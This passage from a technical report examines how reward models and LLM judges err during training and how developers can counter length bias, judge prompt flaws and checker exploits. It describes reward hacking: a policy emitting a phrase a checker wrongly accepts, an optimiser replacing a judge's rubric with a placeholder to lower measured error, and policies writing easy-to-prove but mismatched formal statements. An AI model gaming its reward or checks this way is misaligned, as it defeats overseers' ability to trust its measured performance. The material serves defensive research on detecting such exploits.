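A bias that most annotators share also differs from randomly flipped labels. If annotators usually choose the longer answer, the occasional label in favour of a better short answer will contradict what the reward model has learned, so the new loss will give it almost no weight. The theory allows error rates to vary between comparisons but assumes each rate is below one half, so it excludes comparisons that most annotators get wrong.

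### Removing a preference for length

When an evaluator's bias is known, a developer can try to remove it directly. If the evaluator favors longer answers, the simplest method is to measure how much scores rise with length and subtract that amount.

Length bias is hard to correct because longer answers are sometimes better. Suppose a judge's scores rise by 0.5 points per 100 words, while true quality rises by 0.2 because the longer answers contain more useful detail. Subtracting the full 0.5 would also remove the deserved credit, and the policy would learn to write answers that are too short. A developer can't work out the right deduction, 0.3, from the scores alone, but can estimate it from trusted labels by measuring how the judge's error changes with length.

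Even the right deduction may hold only for the lengths in the sample. If extra words stop improving answers at 400 words, the corrected score still adds 0.2 points per 100 words beyond that, so an 800-word answer would get 0.8 points more than an equally good 400-word answer. Strong optimisation will tend to push answers past 400 words, as in Gao and colleagues' example of length.

If a reward model also favours lists, as in Eisenstein and colleagues' chatbot experiments, correcting for length leaves that bias in place. Correcting an identified bias can therefore raise the peak in true quality, but the remaining biases limit how far it rises.

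### Rewriting the judge's instructions

A developer can also describe an LLM judge's bias in its instructions and tell it to avoid that bias. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a report on systems that rewrite their own prompts, describes six rounds of such attempts. The judge rated the quality of 54 software directories from 1 to 5 and gave overly high scores to tidy code with serious defects.

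The judge initially matched the reference rating 46.3% of the time. Over the next four rounds, Wahi tightened the definitions of the scores, added rules that capped the score for particular defects, and told the judge to verify its reasoning. Agreement stayed between 42.6% and 46.3%. In the last round, Wahi did not change the rubric's content but required the judge to write its rationale before its score. Agreement rose to 51.9%, and the average error fell to 0.57 points from 0.67 at the start.

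The explanation is plausible because a language model writes its output in order, so a rationale written after the score can't influence it. But the gain over the starting version was only three directories out of 54, and Wahi ran each round once. People had rated only 15 of the directories, and a model tuned to their ratings labeled the other 39, so the test mostly measured agreement with another model. Wahi also didn't test whether a policy trained on the improved judge would do any better.

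Automating this process can create new errors even with reference labels. In an early version of Wahi's system, an optimiser replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving ratings, and the software filled in a 3 for every missing one. Because 3 was close to the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system therefore kept the placeholder.

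### Occasional trusted checks during training

Trusted labels can also enter training directly, by replacing the evaluator's reward some of the time. Take the checker that accepts every right answer and every output with a certain phrase, and suppose that outputs with the phrase are always wrong. If an exact check replaces this checker on a fraction $f$ of training steps, the phrase earns an average reward of $1 - f$. Other outputs earn their accuracy, $a$. The phrase keeps its advantage as long as

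$$a < 1 - f$$

With an exact check every ten steps, the phrase earns more reward on average than the policy's other outputs until those outputs are 90% accurate. With a check every two steps, that threshold falls to 50%. GRPO normalises each step separately, which shifts these thresholds somewhat. The pattern still agrees with Egashira and colleagues' finding that models did not exploit a planted error that worked only half the time.

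Exact labels on a random 20% of problems would have about the same effect as an exact check every five steps, so using the phrase would earn more reward than trying to solve the problems until accuracy reached 80%. The labels would work less well if the policy could distinguish the labeled problems from the others, because it could then solve those and use the phrase on the rest.

Penalizing each false acceptance that a check uncovers means fewer checks are needed to discourage the phrase. If the checks cover 10% of steps and other outputs are 20% accurate, the phrase earns less reward on average than other outputs once the penalty exceeds 7 points. GRPO would weaken this penalty, because dividing by the standard deviation keeps every advantage above −2.65 in a group of eight. Dr. GRPO has no such limit, but rare, large penalties make its updates noisier.

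These exact checks do not make the original evaluator more accurate. They change the reward only where they disagree with the evaluator, by replacing its wrong reward with the correct one. Frequent checks can remove the limit that the evaluator's errors impose, but what the policy can learn from the outputs the evaluator gets wrong then depends on how many exact checks the developer can run.

Proof checking can provide trusted verdicts without people. In majority voting, a formal proof could confirm the policy's most common answer before it becomes a label. A program such as Lean can check the proof with near certainty, but Gupta and Joshi point out that it checks only whether the proof fits the formal statement, not whether the statement matches the original problem. They cite a system that translates answers into formal statements and then proves them, and 84.5% of the answers it accepted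 were right. If the policy wrote its own translations, it could learn to produce statements that are easy to prove but don't match the problem.

Trusted labels can also be wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, researchers have found errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset of graded reasoning steps. In one of Wahi's systems, a corrupted label led the optimiser to delete correct legal rules from a prompt so that the output would match the label.

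Trusted labels are more useful when a developer uses them to look for exploitable errors. If 5% of the outputs that an evaluator accepts rely on the same exploit, a random sample of 60 accepted outputs has a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. The developer still has to recognise the pattern, which may take several examples. If the exploit is a particular phrase, the developer can then change the evaluator to ignore it, which corrects the reward for every later output that contains it.
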